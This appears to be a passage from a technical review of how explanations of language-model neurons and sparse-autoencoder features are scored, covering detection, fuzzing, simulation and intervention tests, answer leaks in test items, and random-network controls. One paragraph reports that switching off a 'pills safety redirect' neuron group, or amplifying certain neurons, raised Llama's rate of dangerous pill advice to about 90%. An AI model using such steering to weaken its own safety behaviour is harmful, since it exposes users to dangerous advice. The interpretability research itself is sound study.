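The explanations of Llama's neurons are barely better than random ones, while those of its SAE features are right about four times in five. This seems to contradict Puri and colleagues, who found that text written from a description separated the responses of neurons better than those of SAE features. The studies used different models, descriptions and tests. Unlike the synthetic text test, detection requires a neuron's description to account for the neuron's weak responses too, which may have little to do with its strongest ones.

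Explaining a feature from examples across its whole range of activity, including weak responses, helps on average but can also hide the pattern. Paulo and colleagues examined a feature in Gemma-2 whose strongest examples led to an explanation about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range led to an explanation that also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and detection accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the strongest examples led to a clear explanation about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89, while the wider sample led to a vague one about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

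Detection and fuzzing can give the same explanation very different scores. An explanation about verbs that connect a subject to further information, usually in formal or descriptive writing, scored 0.9 on fuzzing because the judge recognised the right verbs once they were marked. It scored only 0.43 on detection because such verbs also occur in many passages that don't activate the feature. Simulation scores can differ from both. An explanation about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, where the model had to work out which parts of each address activated the feature.

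Across 800 explanations, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation scores, compared with 0.44 for detection scores. Fuzzing scores also correlated best with human ratings of how well 81 explanations fitted particular passages, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. So fuzzing is a reasonable substitute for simulation, and detection adds information about context.

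An accuracy of 0.83 can overstate how well an explanation would work on ordinary text, because half of the test passages activate the feature. If one ordinary passage in 1,000 activates it, then 100,000 passages include 100 that do. A judge that is wrong about 17% of the passages that activate the feature and 17% of those that don't would pick out 83 of the 100 that do, along with about 17,000 that don't, so only about one in 200 of its selections would be right.

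The inactive passages are also easy to reject when researchers choose them at random. If a feature responds to "bank" only when it means a riverbank, the explanation "bank" is too broad, but it would score well because a random sample would probably not include a passage about a savings bank. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses this problem by adding inactive passages in which a similar feature is active. It also has two language models test each other's descriptions, so neither judges its own. Scores still depend heavily on how researchers set up the test, as *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines another problem, which is that a judge may be able to score well without reading the explanation.

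### High scores for wrong explanations

Huang and colleagues tested whether the best explanations by Bills and colleagues deserved their scores. They randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. For each neuron, they ran two tests:

- GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence around each one. The researchers checked how many of these activated the neuron.
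- Software searched a large corpus for words and phrases that activated the neuron. GPT-3.5 then judged how many of them fit the explanation.

The first share is the explanation's precision, and the second is its recall. The researchers checked the generated sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed the incorrect and ambiguous ones.

On average, precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50. In other words, about a third of the text that fit an explanation failed to activate the neuron, and half of the text that activated the neuron didn't fit the explanation. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ and is low if either is low:

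$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The F1 score averaged 0.56, compared with 0 for explanations paired with random neurons. The explanations therefore contain real information, but much less than a simulation score of 0.8 suggests. The F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. All 300 neurons had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, so this result shows that a higher score was no sign of a better explanation among the best-scoring ones, but not that simulation scores are useless in general.

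The researchers give an example of how a half-wrong explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose that a neuron activates only on "2000" and that its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". The simulation score uses ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activity and five chosen at random. The first five all contain "2000", and the simulator correctly predicts activity there. It will make a mistake only if "2001" happens to appear in one of the excerpts. If a share $p$ of the corpus's excerpts contain "2001", the probability that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

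$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

With $p$ at one in 1,000, this is 0.5%. The explanation will get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time, unless "2001" appears alongside "2000" in the first five. If the test instead uses sentences written to fit the explanation, half of them mention "2001" and fail to activate the neuron, so precision is 0.5.

SASC's explanation score would also fall by about half in this case, because it too relies on text written to fit the explanation. But the score would not reveal the opposite error, such as the explanation "year 2000" for a neuron that activates on both years. A recall of 0.50 suggests that this kind of error is common even among the highest-scoring neurons.

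Huang and colleagues found that a neuron with the explanation "days of the week" also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and often failed to activate on a day that didn't follow "on". It seems to respond to a certain kind of noun after "on", of which days of the week are a common example. Another neuron, explained as responding to small or minor changes, responded about as strongly to big or major ones. At least six of 100 explanations the researchers inspected had similar errors involving opposites. More often, the neuron responded to a second, coherent theme unrelated to its explanation, as the neuron for recipes and chess openings does.

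These figures are somewhat harsh because the tests count any activity above zero. If a neuron responds strongly to recipes and faintly to many other things, an explanation that mentions only recipes will have low recall, even if the faint responses hardly matter. The explanations can also be ambiguous. More than 30% of those by Bills and colleagues contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which leaves it unclear whether pasta should count.

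### Two meanings of "causal"

Synthetic text tests are causal in that the text makes the unit respond, as in the brain experiments of Antonello and colleagues. But people who call a neuron's role causal usually mean that its response changes what the model writes, which these tests don't show.

OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron could signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could count sentences. Text with full stops would activate it in either case, and also if no later part of the model used its activity.

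Huang and colleagues tested neurons' effects on the output with interchange interventions, which replace a neuron's value with the value it had on a different prompt:

1. The model reads "The year after 2023 is" and answers 2024.
2. It reads "The year after 2000 is" and answers 2001. The researchers record the neuron's value.
3. The model reads the first prompt again, but the researchers set the neuron to the recorded value.
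4. If the neuron carries the year from the question to the answer, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron alone doesn't determine the answer.

Write $b$ for the first prompt, $s$ for the second, $z$ for the value of neuron $a$ on the second, and $\tau$ for the function that reads the model's answer. The intervention succeeds if

$$\tau\left(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\right) = \tau\left(M(s)\right)$$

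where $M_{a \leftarrow z}$ is the model with the neuron set to $z$. The researchers measured the share of successes over 256 pairs of prompts for each task. They used only tasks that GPT-2 XL could already solve, such as naming a country's capital, putting a verb in the past tense and converting miles to kilometres.

A single neuron is unlikely to determine an answer, so Huang and colleagues also replaced many neurons at once. They grouped neurons whose explanations mentioned the same concept, such as numbers, verbs or locations. These groups covered about 80,000 neurons, 27% of those with explanations. Within a layer, they ranked the neurons by how confidently the explanations linked them to the concept, then replaced anywhere from the top 1% to all of them. For comparison, they replaced the same number of randomly chosen neurons. They also tried replacing neurons that were highly active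 on words for the concept and much less active on other words in the prompts.

Replacing the neurons that the explanations picked out changed the answers about as often as replacing random ones. For numbers only, the explanations did better than random, but still far worse than choosing by measured activity. In the first layer, replacing the 20% of neurons chosen by activity (1,280 of the layer's 6,400) had 80% of the effect of replacing the whole layer. The researchers found no task in which replacing a single neuron changed the answer as expected.

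The intervention tests a stronger claim than many explanations make. A neuron described as responding to "years" might respond equally to 2000 and 2023. Swapping its value between the two prompts would then change nothing, even if the neuron was important for recognising a year. But neurons chosen by their activity also only had to respond to the concept in general, and swapping their values often did change the answer. This suggests that the problem was mostly with the explanations. However, the comparison favours choosing by activity, because that method used the words in the test prompts, whereas the explanations came from general text.

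### Describing what a unit promotes

To steer a model with a unit, people need to know how the unit affects the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used two methods to generate descriptions directly from this effect.

The first uses the last step of a language model, which multiplies the model's internal state by a matrix $W_U$ to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The researchers apply the same step to the feature's own direction, $\mathbf{v}_f$:

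$$\mathbf{w} = W_U \,\text{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}_f)$$

LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling before this step. The tokens that the feature promotes most have the highest scores in $\mathbf{w}$, and those it suppresses have the lowest. GPT-4o mini writes a description from the top 50 and bottom 50 tokens. Computing the scores requires no input text and only one matrix multiplication.

In the second method, the researchers run 32 short random prompts through the model, force the feature to a high value, and record the average change in each token's score. GPT-4o mini then describes the 20 tokens whose scores rise most and the 20 whose scores fall most.

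Gur-Arieh and colleagues test a description by having the model continue three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", while forcing the feature to four increasingly high values. A judge model is given the resulting 12 texts and two similar sets produced by amplifying other features, and picks the set that matches the description. Random guessing would be correct a third of the time.

Descriptions based on promoted tokens generally did better on the output test than those based on activating text, and worse on the synthetic text test, by as much as 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining both kinds of information generally improved results on both tests. The combined descriptions succeeded on the output test about 66% of the time for features from the residual stream and 45–50% for units from inside the layers. If the judge guesses whenever a description fails, descriptions actually work for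 about half of the residual stream features and about a fifth of the units inside the layers.

Output-based descriptions have an advantage partly because the test resembles the method that produces them. The second method amplifies a feature and lists the tokens that become more likely, and the test amplifies the same feature and checks what the model writes. A successful description therefore shows what the feature can do at high strength at every token, but not what it contributes to ordinary text, where its activity is lower and occurs at only a few tokens. Turning the feature off would test that contribution more directly.

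The researchers also compared the two kinds of description for 100 features of Gemma-2. The descriptions were similar for 41 features. For another 23, the promoted tokens pointed to a broader concept than the activating text did. For 23 more, the descriptions covered different but complementary aspects, as with the "trade war" feature. For the remaining 13, they had no clear relationship. All 100 features had descriptions that passed both tests, so agreement is probably lower for features in general.

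Paulo and colleagues found that a feature can be hard to describe by the text that activates it but easy to describe by the output it promotes. One feature makes Gemma-2 write words associated with reputation. Its description based on activating text had a detection accuracy of only 0.6, because the feature is active wherever the next word is likely to concern reputation, and those contexts may otherwise have little in common.

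They measured the effect with what they call intervention scoring. The model continues a prompt once normally and once with the feature amplified, and a second model estimates how probable the explanation $z$ is after reading each continuation. The score is the average of

$$\log p(z \mid \text{amplified text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{normal text})$$

If the probability of "reputation" rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the difference in natural log probability is 2.3. The researchers compare features at a fixed intervention strength, because a strong enough intervention could force the model to repeat one word, which would make almost any feature easy to describe. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so a low score for predicting activity is not a good reason to dismiss a feature as meaningless.

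Researchers have since tried to connect what activates a feature to what it promotes. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studied transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate what a layer does instead of rebuilding its activity. The researchers traced a feature's activity back to earlier words through the model's attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. Then they had the model generate 15 more tokens and estimated which of them the feature influenced. One feature activates on the word "on" and certain verbs. A description based only on those words would miss its main effect, which is to make the model produce phrases such as "the basis of" or "based on".

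Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that amplifying a single transcoder feature rarely moved the model's output towards the concept in the feature's description. This held for every description method they tried, including the older ones. They suspect that many features have overlapping functions, so changing one has little effect, and they suggest intervening on groups of features instead.

### Whether single neurons are the wrong unit

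Huang and colleagues largely agree with a common reply to results like theirs, which is that single neurons are the wrong thing to explain. They think the important structure is spread over many neurons, and they also doubt that natural language is precise enough for such explanations. One of their experiments suggests that grouping neurons by explanation isn't enough. They fitted a simple classifier to 16 neurons with similar explanations, and it predicted where the concept occurs with an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for 16 random neurons.

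In Llama-3.1 8B, using SAE features raised detection accuracy from 0.53 to 0.83, a large improvement in predicting activity. There is less evidence that SAE features make effects on the output easier to describe. In tests by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, SAE features from inside the layers scored in the same 45–50% range as neurons. Features from the residual stream did better, so a feature's location may matter as much as whether an SAE found it.

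*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains groups of ordinary neurons. It uses gradients to find the neurons that contribute most to a particular answer, then groups those that respond to the same words in the prompt and push the answer in the same direction. A language model describes what activates each group and what the group promotes, and another model uses each description to predict the group's effects, as in simulation.

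For eight groups that people had identified in earlier work, predictions based on the language model's descriptions had an average correlation with the measured values of 0.77 for what activates a group and 0.81 for what it promotes. A human expert's descriptions scored 0.78 and 0.65. These scores are much higher than is typical for GPT-2 XL's neurons, but they cover only a narrow set of prompts about cities and state capitals. The language model's scores are also inflated because it made 20 attempts at each description and only the highest score counted.

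Turning groups off provides more convincing evidence. Llama-3.1 8B Instruct gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5% when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When Arora and colleagues turned off a group labelled "Dallas Texas", this fell to 52.7%, and the probability of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Turning off a group labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" instead, with a probability of 93.4%. In both cases the model lost roughly the step that the label names. Most groups had little effect when turned off alone.

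Arora and colleagues then studied a prompt that sometimes gets the same model to give dangerous advice about leftover pills. The model gave such advice in 28% of 50 answers. Turning off 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as expected from the label. Doubling the activity of 23 neurons that respond to the word "ridiculous" in the prompt raised it to 90%.

Two other labels would have misled anyone using them to decide which neurons to turn off. Turning off a group labelled "medication safety deflection" should presumably make harmful advice more common, but it reduced the rate to zero. Turning off a group labelled "unsafe pill advice framing" should make such advice less common, but the rate doubled to 56%.

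## Whether automated scores measure the explanation or the test

Every explanation score comes from a particular test, with its own corpus, examples and judge. If the score measures the explanation, it should stay about the same when researchers change those details, and a judge that never sees the explanation should do badly. Researchers checked both predictions in 2025 and 2026, mostly on SAE features.

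### How much the set-up matters

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Sinie van der Ben and colleagues scored features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They used simulation, detection and fuzzing, in which a judge model predicts a feature's activity from its explanation, and purity, which checks whether the strongest responses fit the explanation. They aimed for about 250 features per experiment and changed one part of the procedure at a time:

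- the corpus (two collections of general text, Wikipedia, or computer code)
- the random sample of activating examples
- the model that wrote the explanation (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording of the explanation, which they paraphrased three times

They measured stability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

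$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score across set-ups. The ICC is 1 if every feature keeps the same score in every set-up, and about 0 if a feature's score in one set-up doesn't help predict its score in another. The researchers call anything below 0.5 poor. Each cell gives the value for Pythia, then for Apertus.

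| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Sample of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explaining model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Detection is the steadiest measure overall, but its scores still depend heavily on the corpus and the sample. Fuzzing is poor in every row. Its scores change when only the wording of the explanation changes, which is worrying because the test is supposed to measure what the explanation means.

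The four choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE's design did, for every measure and both models. For simulation scores on Pythia, the sample of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variation, and the SAE's design for less than 7%. The design's share was largest for detection scores on Apertus, at 11%, but the corpus accounted for 50% there.

The ten best features also changed almost completely from one random sample to another. For simulation, detection and purity, the overlap was near or below the 0.4 features that two sets of ten, drawn independently at random from 250, would share on average. Anyone who uses one of these scores to choose a few features for closer study is therefore choosing more or less at random.

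Some of this instability may be legitimate, since a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. But scores were also unstable between the two general collections, where specialisation is a less likely reason. A new sample of examples also leads to a new explanation, so a changed score may reflect a change in its wording. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the explanations stayed similar by automatic measures, though these could easily miss a small but important difference, such as "small changes" becoming "big changes".

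A low ICC is less of a problem for comparing averages. Suppose a feature's score varies between samples with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the errors are independent, the average over 250 features has a standard error of only about 0.01. Two SAEs tested the same way can then be compared fairly well, even if the scores of individual features are mostly noise. Comparing averages from different papers is riskier, because the set-up can shift all the scores together. On Pythia, the average simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the corpus.

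Two SAEs can also look different on one measure and nearly the same on another. On Pythia, two designs differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation but by only 0.01 on fuzzing. The researchers recommend repeating an evaluation with several random samples and reporting how much the scores and rankings change. They used one judge model and one layer of each language model, so results may be more or less stable in other set-ups.

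### Scoring well without reading the explanation

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (December 2026), Xupeng Chen asked whether the test items themselves reveal the right answers. Chen analysed 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stored for 500 features of GPT-2 small. In each run, a language model judged the marked words in 25 short excerpts, 20 that activated the feature and five that did not.

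The answers leak because the software marks the two kinds of excerpt differently. Suppose a feature is explained as "food preparation" and one excerpt is "She chopped the onions finely". The feature's activity is 10 at "chopped", 2 at "onions", 1 at "finely" and 0 elsewhere. The software marks only words whose activity is at least 30% of the highest in the excerpt, so it marks just "chopped".

Excerpts that don't activate the feature have no active words to mark, so the software marks as many words as are active, on average, in the activating excerpts, rounding up. Three words were active in the onion sentence, although two were too weak to be marked. If the other activating excerpts are similar, the software will mark three words in "He parked the car near the station". A judge can then get both excerpts right without knowing the explanation, by accepting the excerpt with one marked word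 and rejecting the one with three.

In the stored runs, activating excerpts had 1.9 marks on average, compared with 3.6 for the others. Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them with the original type of scoring software, which also reproduced the stored order of the excerpts in every run. The table compares simple rules with the language models that had read the explanations. Balanced accuracy averages the share of activating excerpts a judge accepts and the share of other excerpts it rejects, so guessing gives 0.5.

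| Rule | Features | Rule's balanced accuracy | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the marks, knowing how many the non-activating excerpts have | 500 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Accept excerpts with fewer marks than the run's highest count | 500 | 0.905 | 0.838 |
| The same rule, fixed before the test | 500 new ones | 0.902 | 0.844 |
| Accept excerpts whose middle word has a mark | 500 | 0.979 | 0.838 |

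The rule that reached 0.969 used information from Chen about how many marks the non-activating excerpts have. The next two rows show that a rule can do well without this information, but on 27 runs for the newer model Gemma-2, the result for the unaided rule was inconclusive.

The middle-word rule works because Neuronpedia centered most of the excerpts on the feature's strongest word. This also makes simulation too easy. Predicting activity at the middle word of every excerpt, and nowhere else, gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activity. Jev, a commercial model that Chen used as a simulator, reached only 0.478 using the explanations on a smaller set of these excerpts.

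OpenAI's simulation data for GPT-2 XL have a different weakness. For each neuron, the file lists the five excerpts with the strongest activity before the random ones. Predicting activity throughout those five and none in the rest gives a correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 didn't see this order, but the result shows that a simulator can score fairly well just by telling strong excerpts from random ones, without locating the activity within them.

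This doesn't prove that the language models used these clues. Chen rescored the 500 features after giving both kinds of excerpt the same pattern of marks. The counting and middle-word rules then did no better than chance, but the score of a Llama model that had produced half of the original runs changed by only 0.001. A Gemini model may have used the position clue, since it accepted activating excerpts 24 percentage points less often when the middle word had no mark. Those excerpts may also have been harder to judge, though Llama's acceptance rate on them fell by less than four points.

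Chen also did not show that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong. Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's excerpts had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on excerpts cut at random from ordinary web text, and the planned test for harm to the ranking found none. This is weak reassurance, because the test also never detected harm when Chen planted a position clue in some of the features, although the clue had hardly changed the ranking.

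The random excerpts provide the best evidence that explanations matter. Chen cut 64-token passages so that the strongest word could be anywhere, which removed the position clue, then gave Jev either the right explanation or one belonging to another feature. Over 49 features, Jev's average correlation was 0.331 given the real explanations and 0.013 given the shuffled ones. An open Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 and 0.019. Half of the passages were random, so a simulator could still raise its score by telling strong passages from weak ones, but 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 came from locating the activity within a passage.

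The comparison with shuffled explanations is useful because the excerpts, the judge and the scoring formula stay the same, so any difference in score must come from the explanation. But an explanation can pass this test easily. For a feature that responds only to chopping, "food" will score higher than "legal terms", even though "food" is too broad. Comparing it with a closely related explanation, such as "eating in restaurants", would be a much harder test.

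### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Even an accurate explanation with a high score can reveal little about what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activity, and explained the features in the usual way. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the fuzzing scores were close to those for the trained version, but the gap was larger in small models.

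In a control experiment, a trained model received fresh random noise in place of each word, so a word had a different representation each time it appeared. Fuzzing scores then fell to near chance. The scores therefore depend on some structure in the activity, but a random network can produce that structure. Such a network still responds differently to "onion" and "engine", and an SAE can find a feature that activates whenever "onion" appears.

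The explanation "the word onion" would be correct for that feature. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific words. In trained networks, features in deeper layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected if they represented more abstract topics. A random network is therefore a good control for testing whether a feature reflects something the model learned, but it is much less useful for testing whether the explanation describes what activates the feature.

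Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised part of the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder determines how active each feature is on a given text, and its decoder holds the direction each feature adds when the SAE rebuilds the model's activity. In the main comparison, they forced the decoder's directions to stay close to their random starting points. Explanations of these features averaged 0.87 accuracy in a detection test, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE.

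This control is weaker than it sounds. The directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting points, which allows a similarity of up to 0.6 to some other direction, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in a model of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A "nearly random" direction can therefore align with a real concept far more closely than a random direction typically would.

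More importantly, the encoder was still trained, and it determines which text activates a feature. When the researchers fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30% of the features had explanations with an accuracy above 0.7. This baseline is more relevant to explanations of what activates a feature, and ordinary SAEs beat it easily.

An experiment with artificial data by Korznikov and colleagues provides stronger evidence that SAEs can miss a model's real features. The researchers built activity from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, even though they reproduced about 71% of the variance. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs.

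### Measures that can't detect a wrong phrase

Even with fair test items, some measures give nearly the same score to a right explanation and a wrong one. Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 measures by making the labels for a correct concept too narrow or too broad, as described earlier for SASC's score. Only five reliably fell in both cases: correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

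The sampling matters as much as the formula. When the researchers used all the data, correlation detected overly broad labels for 99.9% of units. When they took half of the sample from the strongest responses and half at random, as OpenAI did for simulation scores, the detection rate fell to 60%. Such a sample contains too few of the ordinary texts that fit the explanation but leave the unit inactive. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is why Huang and colleagues found so many errors in explanations with simulation scores above 0.8.

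Showing people only the examples that activate a unit most strongly is still a common way to check explanations, but it measures only how much of the strong activity the explanation covers. It didn't detect labels that were too broad for a single unit. For example, the label "text in English" would pass for almost any unit in a model trained on English.

Synthetic text tests that compare pairs of texts, such as clarity and PRISM's score, are no better than SASC's difference in averages at telling "dogs" from "animals". They count how often the fitting text gets the higher response, which is essentially what Oikarinen and colleagues call inverse AUC. Inverse AUC fell for only 53% of units when the labels were too narrow.

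Measuring the correlation over a whole corpus would help, but most concepts are so rare that a small random sample may not contain them. For image models, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, showed people more of the inputs that had strong activity and that a model needing little compute predicted would contain the concept. They then gave these oversampled inputs less weight in the calculation. This method needed about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling for similar accuracy, and it should also work for text.

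### Controls for synthetic text tests

None of these researchers audited a test that writes new text from an explanation, so what follows is inferred from their results. Synthetic text tests should be safer in one respect, because the experimenter only measures the text module's response to the text, and the module has no answer to guess. A judge model in a fuzzing test has to choose an answer, and could use the number of marks as a clue.

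Texts that fit an explanation can differ from those that don't in ways unrelated to the explanation. A helper model asked for text about food preparation may write instructions ("Slice the onions thinly"), while its unrelated texts are descriptions ("The train was late"). "Food preparation" would then score highly for a unit that responds to instructions on any topic. The score could also be high just because the fitting texts are longer. Suppose a unit activates at a random 1% of words and the experimenter records the highest response in each text. A ten-word text has about a 10% chance of activating the unit, and a thirty-word text has about a 26% chance.

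**Text from another module's explanation.** The closest equivalent of a shuffled explanation is to test each module on text written for other modules. Let $f_A$ and $f_B$ be the standardised responses of two modules, and let $T_A$ and $T_B$ be the texts written for their explanations. The part of the effect specific to module A is

$$\left[f_A(T_A) - f_A(T_B)\right] - \left[f_B(T_A) - f_B(T_B)\right]$$

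Suppose module A's explanation is "food preparation" and module B's is "laughter". If A responds 0.7 more to the food texts than to the laughter texts, "food preparation" looks like a good explanation. But if B also responds 0.5 more to the food texts, only 0.2 is specific to A. The other 0.5 might come from the food texts being longer or more vivid. B might also happen to respond to food, so it's better to compare A with the average of many other modules.

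GCT already includes part of this control, since its comparison paragraphs are generated from other voxels' phrases. This is a fairer comparison than SASC's, where the unrelated texts are generated with a different instruction. Kopf and colleagues' test of PRISM with other neurons' descriptions serves a similar purpose.

The helper model could write texts in pairs that match in style and differ only in topic, such as "She sliced the onions before her sister arrived" and "She sorted the letters before her sister arrived". Researchers could then apply Chen's idea and check how well a simple rule separates the two sets using only length, punctuation and sentence type. If the rule does well, the texts need rewriting. Matching the texts too closely can weaken the test, though, because a module may respond to a whole scene more than to a single verb.

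In SASC, the same helper model proposes a phrase and writes the text that tests it, so a vague phrase may pass only because the model interprets it the same way both times. For example, the model might call a set of sequences "moments of tension" because they mention doors and footsteps, then write about doors and footsteps when asked for moments of tension. The phrase would pass, but a person who read it might write about an exam. Having another model or a person write the text would reveal this problem. So would paraphrasing the phrase before the writer sees it, as van der Ben and colleagues did for judges.

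Scoring the winning explanation on new texts removes the inflation that comes from choosing the best of five explanations. Repeating this with several new sets would also show how stable the score is. Under the assumptions used earlier, ten texts on each side give a SASC score a standard error of 0.45. If the true scores of different modules also have a standard deviation of 0.45, the ICC between two sets of texts is 0.5, on the border of what van der Ben and colleagues consider poor. With 200 texts on each side, the ICC rises to 0.95.

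When an explanation fails a test on synthetic text, the explanation may be wrong or the unit may respond erratically. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a test that can help tell these apart. They showed a language model 15 excerpts that activate a sparse autoencoder feature, had it write ten similar texts without putting the pattern into words, and counted how many activated the feature.

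Most features did well, but of the 1,347 whose explanations had scored at least 0.9 in a standard automated test, 82 responded to no more than half of the new texts. Poor writing doesn't seem to be the cause. People who didn't know where each text came from rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves. The new texts also weren't copies, since they shared long strings of words with the examples slightly less often than the examples did with one another.

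Running this test alongside SASC would make failures easier to interpret. If text written from examples activates a unit and text written from the phrase does not, the phrase probably leaves out something present in the examples. If neither activates the unit, a better phrase may not exist. GCT's prompts combine the phrase with example sequences, so its results can't separate their effects. Adding a version with the phrase alone would help.

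Every control takes scanner time that could be used to test another voxel. A GCT story could test four phrases with four paragraphs each, instead of 17 phrases with one paragraph each. For each phrase, the usual writer would write the first paragraph, and a different writer who sees only the phrase would write the second. The third would cover a closely related topic, and the fourth would keep the style and setting but change the subject. For the "food preparation" voxel, the third might describe a family eating in a restaurant, and the fourth might describe someone repairing a bicycle at the kitchen table.
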